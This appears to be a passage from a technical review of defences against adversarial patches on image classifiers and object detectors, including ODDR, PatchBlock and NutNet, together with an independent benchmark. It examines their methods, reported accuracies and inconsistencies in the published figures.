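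The improvement against 38×38 patches suggests that compression can disrupt some attacks, unless fine-tuning accounts for all of the improvement. But the experiments don't include an attacker who designs patches with the compression in mind. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that knowing about the compression would not help an attacker, even though attackers had defeated detectors based on principal components, a close relative of SVD, in 2017.

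### Compressing only the masked window

ODDR applies SVD only to the square mask that its isolation forest places, then pastes the compressed square back into the image. It can compress this small area much more than DefensiveDR compresses the whole image. In its main experiments, ODDR kept 70% to 85% of the information, compared with 90% to 99% for DefensiveDR. The smaller area also takes much less computation because the work grows with the cube of the width, so a 50-pixel window needs about one ninetieth of the arithmetic of a 224-pixel image.

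How much of the patch remains depends heavily on how ODDR measures information. The table gives approximate values for a 50×50 window in which every pixel has a random brightness between 0 and 1. Real patches have more structure, but Tarchoun and colleagues found that the entropy of an optimised patch is close to that of random noise.

| Share kept | Components, by the sum | Noise variance left | Components, by the squares | Noise variance left |
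|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 28 | 92% | 7 | 40% |
| 70% | 19 | 78% | 1 | 4% |

If ODDR uses the sum, as described, compression barely changes a noisy patch. If it uses the squares, a setting of 70% turns the window almost uniformly grey, much like filling it with its average colour. The code is proprietary, so outsiders can't check which measure produced the published results.

The same question applies to PatchBlock, which keeps 85% to 90% of the information in windows of 50×50 pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe its setting as a ratio of singular values. On a window of pure noise, that setting would preserve at least nine tenths of the variance. Yet both defences reportedly improve accuracy by a large amount. Perhaps the software uses the squared singular values, or perhaps small changes disrupt a patch more than one would expect from the remaining variance. The second explanation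 would be surprising for the Google patch, which has to keep working after rotation and rescaling.

Using the sum also preserves more components in the windows that should be weakened. A window of plain wall has one dominant component, and SVD may discard everything else. A noisy window has many components of similar strength, so SVD must keep more of them to reach the same share, and a more disordered patch therefore retains more of its components.

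### Is it better to fill the mask or compress it?

Compression makes most sense when the mask is unreliable. A 50×50 mask centred on a 38×38 patch contains 1,056 pixels of scenery, or 42% of the mask's area, and a mask in the wrong place contains only scenery. Filling the mask with one colour destroys all the scenery inside it.

| Method | What remains of the patch under the mask | What remains of the scenery under the mask |
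|---|---|---|
| Black filling | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mean filling | Its contribution to an average colour | Its contribution to the same colour |
| Inpainting | Nothing | A guess based on the surroundings |
| Truncated SVD | Its strongest components | Its strongest components |

Inpainting can also go wrong if the mask is too small. Jedi fills in the masked area from the edge inwards, so any part of the patch just outside the mask can spread into the repaired area. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer SVD and mean filling partly because these methods need less computation than inpainting with a neural network. They cite Jedi as an example of the latter, although Jedi doesn't use its network for the inpainting.

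Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested ODDR with SVD and with replacing the masked pixels by their lowest, highest or average value. SVD was up to 15% better on ImageNet, presumably in percentage points of accuracy. That figure may come from the comparison with the worst replacement, so the advantage over mean filling could be smaller. The ODDR paper notes that mean filling works well when the mask closely matches the patch, and that SVD helps most with false alarms. ODDR's fixed quota makes false alarms likely. The PatchBlock paper mentions blacking out and blurring as simpler options but doesn't report a comparison.

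For object detectors, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that simple methods such as black filling generally work well. This may be consistent with the ODDR experiment, because the best method depends on where the masks fall.

As an invented example, suppose that when the mask is on the patch, the model is right 78% of the time with black filling and 74% with SVD, because SVD leaves some of the attack behind. When the mask is on the main object instead, the model is right 40% of the time with black filling and 70% with SVD. Black filling is then better overall only if fewer than about 12% of the masks land on the object.

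The location of wrongly masked pixels matters more than their number. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD often masks large areas of background but still protects detectors well on digital images. In tests with printed patches and a phone camera, PAD tended to mark people as patches, and several other defences performed better. Masking pavement barely affects a person detector, but the detector misses anyone the mask covers, which is the error the attacker wanted.

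The task may also favour black filling. A patch that hides someone usually covers only part of the body, so a detector can still recognise the head and legs around a black square. An image classifier may have only one small object to rely on. Mask accuracy and task both differ between the two studies, so we can't tell which one explains the result. A fair test would apply every filling method to the same masks, including perfect ones and masks placed on clean images.

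Newer defences still mask patches outright. *AntiStyler*, a defence for detectors presented at CVPR 2026, masks pixels that have the "random" style typical of attacks, then cleans up the mask with spatial filters.

### Compression as a detector in NutNet

Lin and colleagues' defence, NutNet, uses compression to find the patch. It passes small blocks of the image through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. The network is trained to rebuild clean images, so a block it rebuilds badly probably contains something foreign.

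NutNet prevents a patch from influencing its own compression because its parameters stay fixed after training. It has to encode a new patch using a representation designed for ordinary scenery, whereas SVD computes new components for every image, including any needed to represent the patch. The two methods are otherwise closely related. An autoencoder with only linear layers, trained to minimise squared error, retains the same directions as a principal component analysis of its training data.

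For a detector that takes 416×416-pixel images, NutNet cuts each image into a 32×32 grid of non-overlapping blocks, each 13×13 pixels. A small patch would have little effect on the reconstruction error of an entire image, but it can fill most of a block. Lin and colleagues chose this block size after finding that patches in earlier attacks usually needed to be at least about one thirtieth of the image's height to work, or roughly 14 pixels here.

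A 40-pixel patch completely covers at least four blocks wherever it is placed, but a 13-pixel patch that straddles four blocks might fill no more than 29% of any of them. Smaller blocks would make the 13-pixel patch easier to detect but cause more false alarms. Larger blocks, such as 26×26 or 52×52 pixels, preserve more of the scene's context but make small patches easier to miss.

Training on clean images alone doesn't work, because the autoencoder can learn to copy whatever it receives. It would then rebuild patches perfectly too. Lin and colleagues prevent this with what they call destructive training. They stretch and scale blocks of random noise, paste them onto clean images, and train the network to turn the result into noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If x is a clean image, E the autoencoder and H(x, t) the image with noise t pasted on, the training minimises

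Dist(x, E(x)) + |mean(E(H(x, t)))| + Dist(variance(E(H(x, t))), 1)

Dist measures how far apart two images or numbers are. The first term trains the network to copy clean images accurately, and the other two degrade its copies of noisy ones. The published formula omits the absolute value around the mean. Without it, the network could reduce the loss by making the mean as negative as possible, rather than bringing it to zero as intended.

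NutNet uses noise in place of patches, so it needs no examples of actual attacks. The method depends on the network treating an unfamiliar patch like noise rather than scenery. Lin and colleagues argue that patches always differ from clean images in their meaning, texture or colour. But a block of 13×13 pixels is too small to show much meaning, so NutNet would have to detect a natural-looking patch mainly by its texture or colour.

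NutNet turns the reconstruction errors into a mask in two steps, which Lin and colleagues call DualMask. It first selects every block whose average error exceeds one threshold, then masks only the pixels in those blocks whose own error exceeds a second threshold. It can therefore mask a patch of any shape, even though the blocks are square.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 for blocks and 0.2 for pixels. A block on the patch's edge has 60 patch pixels with an error of 0.5 and 109 background pixels with an error of 0.02. Its average error is 0.19, so NutNet selects the block and masks only the 60 patch pixels. Another block shows a thin railing, with five pixels at 0.5 and the other 164 at 0.02. Its average error is 0.03, so NutNet doesn't mask the railing.

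The pixel threshold can also leave holes in the mask, because the autoencoder may rebuild some patch pixels well. The attack can still fail if the patch pixels that show through these holes no longer form the pattern that fools the detector. This could explain why NutNet had the lowest attack success rate in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues despite only average mask accuracy.

NutNet's autoencoder has three layers in its encoder, three in its decoder, and about 5,000 parameters in total. SAC, a defence that trains a segmentation network to outline patches, has about a million. Lin and colleagues tested NutNet with six detectors. It raised average precision from 49.3% to 72.6% against patches that hide objects. It reduced the score from 80.1% to 2.0% against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there, for which lower is better. It increased processing time by 8% and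 lowered performance on clean images by 0.4%.

Like Z-Mask, NutNet does not have to remove a fixed amount of every image, so it can leave a clean image unchanged. How often it does so depends on how well the training images represent the scenes the camera will film, since an unfamiliar fabric or an unusual road surface may also be hard to reconstruct.

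## What the combined defences report on known patches

In their own tests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that ODDR brings accuracy close to that of a model under no attack. The attacker in those tests optimises each patch against the model without accounting for the defence. Some steps of ODDR and PatchBlock still look fragile in theory, such as the fixed quota of flagged fragments and the mild compression.

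### ODDR on image classifiers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested ODDR on six classifiers, using a sample of 1,000 images and four attacks: the Google patch, LaVAN, GDPA and Shape Matters, which adjusts the patch's outline as well as its texture. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly, without a defence before the arrow and with ODDR after it. The Google and LaVAN patches measure 38×38 pixels.

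| Attack | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 81.2 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| Google patch | 39.3 → 79.1 | 38.8 → 75.6 | 39.1 → 72.8 | 38.2 → 77.6 | 36.7 → 83.1 | 35.9 → 81.9 |
| LaVAN | 10.1 → 74.1 | 10.2 → 70.2 | 11.1 → 71.1 | 10.9 → 77.1 | 9.2 → 82.9 | 6.9 → 81.2 |
| GDPA | 56.4 → 73.1 | 55.8 → 72.6 | 60.1 → 71.8 | 62.1 → 72.9 | 68.4 → 82.6 | 69.8 → 81.8 |
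| Shape Matters | 15.1 → 78.3 | 16.4 → 72.8 | 17.1 → 71.9 | 12.8 → 74.1 | 11.9 → 82.3 | 13.4 → 80.8 |

Against the Google patch, ODDR restores between 93% and 96% of the lost accuracy for every model. It works as well on transformers as on convolutional networks, which makes sense because it only changes the image. On Caltech-101, ODDR raises ResNet-152's accuracy on patched images from 48.6% to 90.8%, compared with 94.1% without a patch.

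GDPA does the least damage to undefended models, but ODDR repairs less of it. With ODDR, ResNet-152 ends up 8.1 points below its clean accuracy under GDPA, compared with 2.1 points under the Google patch. GDPA chooses a position for each image, so its patches may often cover part of the main object, and no defence can recover what the patch hides. The two transformers end up only about 3 points below their clean accuracy, perhaps because they cope better with a partly hidden object.

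### Larger patches and clean images

ODDR's accuracy does not fall as the patch grows. These are the results for ResNet-152.

| Patch size | Google patch, no defence | Google patch, ODDR | LaVAN, no defence | LaVAN, ODDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38×38 | 39.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 | 74.1 |
| 41×41 | 21.4 | 79.6 | 7.9 | 76.9 |
| 44×44 | 14.6 | 80.1 | 4.9 | 76.3 |
| 47×47 | 9.3 | 78.9 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| 50×50 | 4.9 | 80.3 | 1.9 | 75.4 |

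ODDR did better than the group's earlier defences at the largest patch size. Against a 50×50 Google patch, ResNet-50's accuracy was 77.8% with ODDR, 67.4% with Anomaly Unveiled and 24.5% with DefensiveDR.

ODDR's 77.8% accuracy on patched images is surprisingly high. Without a defence, ResNet-50 classifies only 4.5% of them correctly, and its accuracy on clean images is 78.4%, so ODDR must neutralise the patch in nearly every image that the classifier would get right without one. But if the highest-scoring fragment lies in a corner of the patch, even ODDR's largest mask covers only about half of the patch. Either the forest usually gives a central fragment the highest score, or compressing part of a patch is often enough to make it ineffective.

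ODDR slightly lowers accuracy on clean images, from 81.2% to 79.8% for ResNet-152, from 78.4% to 77.3% for ResNet-50 and from 74.2% to 73.2% for VGG-19. On Caltech-101, the same models lose between 1.3 and 2.0 points. With ResNet-152, ODDR raises overall accuracy if more than about 3.4% of images carry a 38×38 Google patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images with ODDR for Inception v3, the transformers, the person detectors or the depth model.

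Two of the scores in the table, 80.1% and 80.3%, are higher than the 79.8% that ODDR achieves on clean images. Sampling error is enough to explain the difference. For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 images, the 95% margin is about ±2.5 points, and the gap between 79.8% and 80.3% is only five images. The difference could also be real, because the patch may take up most of the quota of flagged fragments, which on a clean image falls entirely on scenery.

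It is also unclear whether every column comes from the same 1,000 images. ResNet-50's undefended accuracies at all five sizes, for both the Google patch and LaVAN, are identical to those in the papers on Anomaly Unveiled and DefensiveDR, which used 10,000 images. A new sample of 1,000 would almost never reproduce all ten numbers, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues probably reused the old baselines. The "before" and "after" figures may therefore describe different images. That could shift a result by a few points, but it can't explain gains of 40 to 75 points.

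### Where the headline figures come from

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report in the abstract of the final ICCV version that ODDR raises accuracy under the Google patch from 39.26% to 79.1%, compared with 53.86% for LGS, 60% for Jujutsu and 64.34% for Jedi. The August 2024 preprint has the same comparison. Most of these numbers match results from separate experiments.

| Figure in the abstract | Where the same figure appears | Classifier |
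|---|---|---|
| 39.26%, no defence | Tarchoun and colleagues' test of Jedi | ResNet-50 |
| 64.34%, Jedi | Tarchoun and colleagues' test of Jedi | ResNet-50 |
| 53.86%, LGS | Chen and colleagues' test of Jujutsu | ResNet-50, according to the PatchBlock paper |
| 79.1%, ODDR | ODDR's own results | ResNet-152 |

The PatchBlock paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues also lists Jujutsu's 60% under ResNet-50. So ODDR's abstract compares ODDR on a stronger classifier with other defences on a weaker one. On ResNet-50, ODDR scores 75.6%, which reduces its lead over Jedi from 14.8 to 11.3 points.

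Even that comparison gives ODDR an unfair advantage, because Jedi's ResNet-50 started from a lower clean accuracy, as in the comparison with Anomaly Unveiled. Jedi finished 9.8 points below its clean accuracy and ODDR finished 2.8 points below its own, so a fairer estimate of ODDR's lead is about 7 points.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that ODDR also beats Jedi on other classifiers. Against the Google patch, it leads by 10.8 points on Inception v3 and 11.3 on Swin. Against GDPA on Inception v3, it leads by only 1.5 points (72.9% to 71.4%), which is too small a difference to mean much with 1,000 images.

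The ODDR paper's claim of a gain of "up to 13%" over whole-image compression has a similar problem. The figure matches the difference between ODDR's 79.1% and DefensiveDR's 66.2%, but those results come from different classifiers, with DefensiveDR's from ResNet-50. On the same classifier, the gain is 9.4 points.

Tuning may have raised ODDR's scores further. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the confidence, the mask size and the share of information kept after SVD that gave the best results, and don't mention using separate images for this. If they tuned on the test images, some of the reported accuracy comes from settings that happen to suit those images. The effect may be small, because they report that accuracy changes little over a range of settings before it drops. But they give only a range of settings for the main experiments and don't say which values produced which result. If the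 best values differ between patches, a defender facing an unknown patch would get lower accuracy than they report.

### Detecting people and estimating depth

For person detection, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a YOLO detector and AdvYOLO patches. The table shows their scores in percent. They call the first two columns accuracy and the third average precision.

| Dataset | No patch | Patch, no defence | Patch, with ODDR | Counts that fit the scores |
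|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (outdoor) | 96.42 | 39.28 | 83.21 | 27, 11 and 23 out of 28 |
| CASIA (indoor) | 96.77 | 32.25 | 93.54 | 30, 10 and 29 out of 31 |

The text of the August 2024 preprint gives defended scores of 93.54% for INRIA and 83.21% for CASIA, but a second table in the preprint lists 82.14% for INRIA and 93.54% for CASIA. The text probably swaps the two datasets. Its 83.21% also looks like a misprint of 82.14%, which is 23 out of 28 and fits the other INRIA scores.

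The ODDR paper doesn't state how many images these tests used, but all the scores fit samples of 28 for INRIA and 31 for CASIA. If those sizes are right, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 92% for INRIA and from 79% to 98% for CASIA. The paper also reports a test with another detector, Faster R-CNN, on part of INRIA. Its scores of 100%, 33.33% and 86.66% fit a sample of 15. Because they match whole-number fractions of 15, these scores also suggest that the third column is the share of correct results rather than average precision.

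The paper defines "recovery rate" as the share of successful attacks that the defence repairs, but the 61.29% it reports for CASIA is exactly the gain in percentage points (93.54 minus 32.25). If the sample was 31 images, 20 attacks succeeded and ODDR repaired 19 of them, the true recovery rate would be 95%, so the error understates how well the defence works.

By contrast, the comparison with Jedi on INRIA favours ODDR. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list 28.03% for Jedi, but Tarchoun and colleagues obtained that score with a detector that reached only 53.22% without a patch. ODDR's detector reached 96.42% without a patch. For CASIA, Chattopadhyay and colleagues list 80% for Jedi, although Tarchoun and colleagues reported 88.21%.

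ODDR also did well against the naturalistic patches of Hu and colleagues in indoor scenes. On the indoor CASIA dataset, robust average precision was 87.5% with ODDR, 67% with Jedi and 50% with LGS. On the outdoor INRIA dataset, the scores were 65%, 63% and 55%. ODDR's lead over Jedi on INRIA would be less than one image in a sample of 28, and its recovery rate was lower, at 47% compared with Jedi's 51%. A natural-looking patch in a busy outdoor scene was therefore ODDR's hardest detection test, as expected of a method that looks for fragments unlike the rest of the picture.

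The depth experiment used MIMdepth, a model that estimates distances from a single image, on the KITTI collection of road scenes. The attack was SSAP, a patch that distorts the estimated depth of a target object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured three errors:

| Measure | Patch, no defence | Patch, with ODDR |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth error on the target | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Share of the target's pixels with an error above 0.1 | 99% | 21% |
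| Mean squared error over the image | 0.53 | 0.04 |

All three measure the difference from the model's own output without the patch, so they don't show whether the estimated distances are correct. ODDR removes about four fifths of the average error, but the distances for a fifth of the object are still noticeably wrong. Those errors could be large, because if the other pixels were perfect, the affected ones would have an average error of about 0.5, close to the error under the undefended attack. For a car, a badly wrong distance in a small region may be worse than a slight error everywhere.

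### PatchBlock on small devices

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on a Lambda Tensorbook laptop and on two of Nvidia's small computers for robots and cameras, the Jetson Orin and the less powerful Orin Nano. The defence runs on the CPU and the classifier on the GPU. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet with the Google patch.

| Device | Classifier | No patch | Patch, no defence | Patch, PatchBlock | Seconds per image for PatchBlock |
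|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensorbook | VGG-19 | 75.4 | 0.45 | 62.05 | 0.072 |
| Tensorbook | ResNet-50 | 79.45 | 3.0 | 68.65 | 0.074 |
| Tensorbook | ViT-16 | 83.85 | 0.0 | 77.90 | 0.073 |
| Orin | VGG-19 | 77.25 | 0.55 | 64.80 | 0.205 |
| Orin | ResNet-50 | 79.60 | 3.0 | 67.95 | 0.204 |
| Orin | ViT-16 | 84.35 | 0.05 | 78.10 | 0.198 |
| Orin Nano | VGG-19 | 78.15 | 0.7 | 65.45 | 0.317 |
| Orin Nano | ResNet-50 | 78.55 | 3.05 | 66.0 | 0.318 |
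| Orin Nano | ViT-16 | 83.95 | 0.05 | 78.10 | 0.316 |

The device shouldn't affect accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the variation to random samples of 1,000 images, but scores such as 79.45% and 0.05% would need at least 2,000.

One of PatchBlock's results against LaVAN is probably an error. With PatchBlock, ViT-16 scored 73.1% on the Tensorbook, 72.85% on the Orin and 83.20% on the Orin Nano. The method and the classifier are the same on all three, and sampling can't explain a 10-point difference, so the last figure may be a misprint for 73.20%.

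PatchBlock has the best score in the paper's comparison of defences on ResNet-50, at 68.65%, just above Anomaly Unveiled at 67.10%. The comparison omits ODDR, whose 75.6% would have ranked first, although the text discusses ODDR and compares its speed. PatchBlock's lead over Anomaly Unveiled also depends on which sample one picks, since PatchBlock scored 66.0% on the Orin Nano.

The attacks also differed in strength. The patch in PatchBlock's test reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.0%, while the patch against which Anomaly Unveiled reached 67.10% reduced it only to 38.8%. The 50×50 Google patch is closer in strength to the one in PatchBlock's test, reducing accuracy to 4.5%. Against the Google patch, ODDR reached 77.8% and Anomaly Unveiled 67.4%. PatchBlock therefore seems about as accurate as Anomaly Unveiled and roughly 9 points less accurate than ODDR, although its paper doesn't give the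 patch size.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that PatchBlock only minimally reduces accuracy on clean images, but they don't report that accuracy with the defence running. This matters because PatchBlock has no step that would leave a clean image unchanged.

For person detection, PatchBlock raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA. These percentages are consistent with sample sizes of 14 and 41. The scores are identical on all three devices, so they probably come from the same images and aren't three separate confirmations.

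### Running time and energy

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that ODDR takes 0.034 seconds per ImageNet image and 0.041 seconds per frame for person detection on a desktop CPU. ResNet-50 takes 0.019 seconds on a GPU. If ODDR and ResNet-50 run one after the other, the defence almost triples the time per image. An isolation forest's running time grows in proportion to its number of trees, which the preprint gives as both 500 and 100, so it is unclear which version these timings describe.

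The PatchBlock paper compares three defences directly.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Energy per batch, in joules |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | 0.317 | 15.83 |
| ODDR | 0.431 | 20.57 |
| Jedi | 1.133 | 48.87 |

PatchBlock needs 26% less time and 23% less energy than ODDR. The time of 0.317 seconds matches the Orin Nano, but the paper reports that the power readings came from sensors on the Tensorbook, so the two columns may describe different machines. The batch size for the energy figures is also unclear. Elsewhere the paper mentions batches of two to four images. If the energy figures use the same batch size, PatchBlock would use between 4 and 8 joules per image.

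PatchBlock is slower than the classifiers it protects. On the Tensorbook it takes 0.074 seconds per image, while ResNet-50 takes 0.018. Running the defence on the CPU while the GPU classifies the previous image saves some time, but the slower step still limits throughput. Chattopadhyay and colleagues process images in batches to keep both processors busy. Batching preserves the classifier's speed only if the CPU can clean several images in about the time it takes to clean one.

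PatchBlock takes between 0.3 seconds on the Tensorbook and 1.4 seconds on the Orin Nano for the larger images used in person detection. The paper describes this as feasible for real-time use. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds, so on the Orin Nano, the smallest device, the defence would suit a door camera better than a vehicle.

### What tests with ordinary patches can establish

These experiments establish that ODDR can find and weaken several well-known patches, and the gains are far too large to come from sampling error or mismatched baselines. Example heatmaps from Chattopadhyay and colleagues also support this finding. They show that the patch influences the classifier most before the defence runs, and that the original object does afterwards. ODDR is therefore useful against an attacker who copies a published patch, or who knows the model but doesn't suspect that anything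 cleans the image first.

The reported accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence, because that attacker can always use the ordinary patch if no other patch does more damage. If ResNet-152 with ODDR classifies 79.1% of images correctly under the ordinary Google patch, its accuracy under the best attack with a patch of that size can't be higher, apart from sampling error. How much lower it might be depends on how easily an attacker can make a patch that the isolation forest ranks as normal or that survives the compression. Zheng and colleagues found in an independent benchmark that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences.

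Chattopadhyay and colleagues report adaptive tests for ODDR but not for PatchBlock. The PatchBlock preprint assumes an attacker who knows the model's architecture and the "defense strategy". The final version changes "defense strategy" to "other details" and reports the same accuracy figures.

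## Independent tests on unfamiliar and natural-looking patches

Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves chose the patches, the images and the scores of rival defences for ODDR's tests. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues put eleven defences through a common set of tests, which included patches that look like dogs. The eleven included LGS, Jedi, Z-Mask, PAD and NutNet, but not ODDR.

### The benchmark and its ranking

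Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches for 11 object detectors. They made one patch per detector with each of eight methods, and six patches in total with the other five. Each patch appears in 1,000 images, for a total of 94,000. The images come from INRIA and from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Most of the patches hide people, and in those images every labelled person carries one. The attacker knew the detector but, in the main tests, didn't design the patch around the defence.

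Two of the eleven defences are certified, and three of the other nine are new here. Adyolo adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector recognises. NAPGuard is a separate detector trained to find natural-looking patches, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model guided by text prompts to find and repaint patches. The table gives average precision for detecting people, in percent. The worst case is the lowest score across all combinations of detector and attack.

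| Defence | Patched images, mean | Patched images, worst case | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | not given | 92.70 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
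| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The top three defenses have nearly equal means, but NutNet's worst case is 9 to 15 points better than those of the other two. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, compared with 0.07 seconds for NutNet.

NutNet's false alarms lowered average precision on clean images by 3.3 points here, whereas Lin and colleagues reported a loss of 0.4% in the original NutNet paper. For YOLOv7, which the patches harmed least, NutNet even lowered the score on patched images, from 65.14% to 63.66%.

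The LGS row reports a modified version of the 2018 method. Zheng and colleagues kept its detection of sharp texture but filled the suspicious area as the other defences do, because attackers now optimise most patches to be smooth, and darkening single pixels no longer removes them. The 71.58% therefore reflects LGS's detector but not its original smoothing, which would probably do worse.

Z-Mask's low rank doesn't seem to depend on the type of attack. Zheng and colleagues also tested patches that make a detector report a person who isn't there. A lower score is better on this test. On YOLOv2, Z-Mask reduced the score from 35.43% to 6.5%, but LGS reduced it to 3.13%, and PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero. On the SSD detector, Z-Mask raised the score from 2.99% to 12.01%.

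The undefended score of 30.74% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues report separate scores for five attacks, which average 51.9% without a defence. Even if the other three attacks made for every detector had reduced average precision to zero, the average of all eight would be about 32%. The defended scores do match, with the five-attack average within 4 points of the overall mean for all six defences in the breakdown. Either the breakdown covers different detectors, or the 30.74% covers only the stronger attacks. In the second case, the table exaggerates how much each defence helps, although the ranking stays the same.

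### What the benchmark implies for ODDR

The ODDR paper lists much lower scores than the benchmark for two of these defences, LGS and Jedi. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 21% for LGS and 28.03% for Jedi against the AdvYOLO patch on INRIA, citing YOLOv4 as the detector. With that detector, LGS averages 73.78% in the benchmark and Jedi averages 61.71%. Even against the most damaging attack, they score 48.53% and 51.05%.

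The benchmark differs from the ODDR paper's setup in that it mixes INRIA with COCO, averages over many patches and changes how LGS fills its mask. But the ODDR paper's own figures are also odd. Its undefended detector scored 39.28% on the patched INRIA images, so its figures for LGS and Jedi, taken literally, would mean that both defences made the detector worse. Jedi's figure comes from Tarchoun and colleagues' experiment with a weaker detector, and the LGS figure may have a similar origin. ODDR's lead over both defences in person detection is therefore probably much smaller than its paper suggests.

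No outside group seems to have published a test of ODDR or PatchBlock. ODDR's code is proprietary, so outside testers would have to rebuild the defence from the paper and guess several settings.

### Why better masks did not protect better

NAPGuard produced the most accurate masks in the benchmark, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. The results against the AdvYOLO patch show that mask accuracy and attack success rate are only loosely related.

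| Defence | Overlap between mask and patch | Average precision for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.89 |
| SAC | 20.92 | 52.37 |
| PAD | 21.35 | 68.36 |
| NutNet | 20.80 | 72.32 |
| NAPGuard | 65.18 | 74.36 |

SAC, PAD and NutNet have almost the same overlap, yet their average precision differs by up to 20 points. NAPGuard's overlap is three times NutNet's, but its average precision is only 2 points higher.

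Overlap counts a missed patch pixel and a wrongly masked background pixel as equally bad. If a patch has 2,500 pixels, a mask that covers 525 of them and nothing else has an overlap of 21%, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch and 9,400 pixels of pavement. The small mask leaves 79% of the patch in place, while the large one removes the whole patch and hides only some pavement from the detector. SAC tends to make small masks that stay inside the patch, and PAD tends to make large ones that extend beyond it.

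Zheng and colleagues found that the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them. A larger patch covers more of the person and gives the attacker more pixels to work with, so locating it accurately does not ensure that the detector is protected.

They propose a way to tell from overlap alone whether a defence masks too much background. They calculate overlap both by pooling the pixels of all images, which gives large patches more weight, and by averaging the overlap of each image. They take a pooled score below the per-image average as a sign of excess masking. By that rule, NutNet should not mask too much background, but their supplement lists it among the defences that mistake background for patch, and its performance also drops on clean images. Measuring the detector's average precision directly, as they also recommend, avoids this problem.

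### Natural-looking patches are weaker but harder to find

The benchmark includes two naturalistic patches, the dog made with Hu and colleagues' image generator and a Pomeranian made with a diffusion model. The table compares them with AdvYOLO and two other conspicuous patches, T-SEA and TC-EGA, again by average precision for people.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | Adyolo | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
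|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvYOLO | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 57.34 | 74.36 | 51.59 | 72.32 |
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 73.55 | 56.30 | 79.21 | 47.58 | 68.03 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 58.75 | 72.78 | 64.32 | 68.20 | 59.98 | 80.16 |
| Dog | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 75.48 | 81.26 | 67.51 | 80.50 |
| Pomeranian | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 72.16 | 74.01 | 72.08 | 81.32 |

The defences add at most 13 points against the two dog patches, compared with up to 43 against the others, partly because the dog patches left less to restore. If the detectors score about 93% on clean images, the dog patch removes 19 points and T-SEA removes 56. PAD then restores 50% of the loss from the dog, 62% from the Pomeranian and 66% from T-SEA, so a patch's natural appearance reduces PAD's effectiveness only moderately.

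SAC hardly ever finds the dog patch, and its masks overlap it by only 0.07%. Adyolo does little better, and DIFFender lowers the score against the dog patch by 6 points.

An attacker who only wants to evade the detector would still choose a conspicuous patch, because each of the six defences in the table scores lowest against one of these (AdvYOLO, T-SEA or TC-EGA). A natural-looking patch is more useful when people are also watching, since a guard may notice a garish square but not a picture of a dog.

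Earlier work attributed naturalistic patches' ability to evade defences to their high frequencies (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels), which were thought to resemble those of the surroundings, while those of ordinary patches were unusual. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies and found little difference between the two kinds of patch. They argue instead that naturalistic patches come from a different data distribution, which the defences haven't learned.

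Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a trained network extracts. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID between any two of the three conspicuous types is between 57 and 75. The naturalistic types have an FID of 138 from each other and between 149 and 173 from the conspicuous types, so the training data for a defence trained on conspicuous patches includes nothing similar to them.

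By the same measure, FID, the naturalistic patches are further from clean images (156 and 159) than the conspicuous ones are (91 to 127). So if FID captures what matters, the naturalistic patches are unlike the patches in the training data but don't resemble clean scenery either. This fits the results for PAD and NutNet, which learn from no real patches and gained the most against the two dog patches combined. It fits DIFFender's results less well, and the FID gaps were smaller for patches made against the transformer-based detector DDETR.

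TC-EGA is a better test because its patch for YOLOv2 doesn't look natural but is at least 142 away from every other type of patch. If distribution is what matters, that patch should also evade trained defences, and it does. On YOLOv2, NAPGuard reached 72.87% against T-SEA but only 47.48% against TC-EGA.

ODDR doesn't learn from example patches either, so a lack of training data can't explain why it struggles with naturalistic patches in busy outdoor scenes. The more likely cause is that a patch resembling a photo of a dog has ordinary fur, shading and colours.

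### Training on one patch and meeting another

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own patches and tested them on seven attacks, two of which, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were missing from the new training data. Retraining raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points, but more than half of the total gain came from those two attacks. SAC's score against AdvCloak rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

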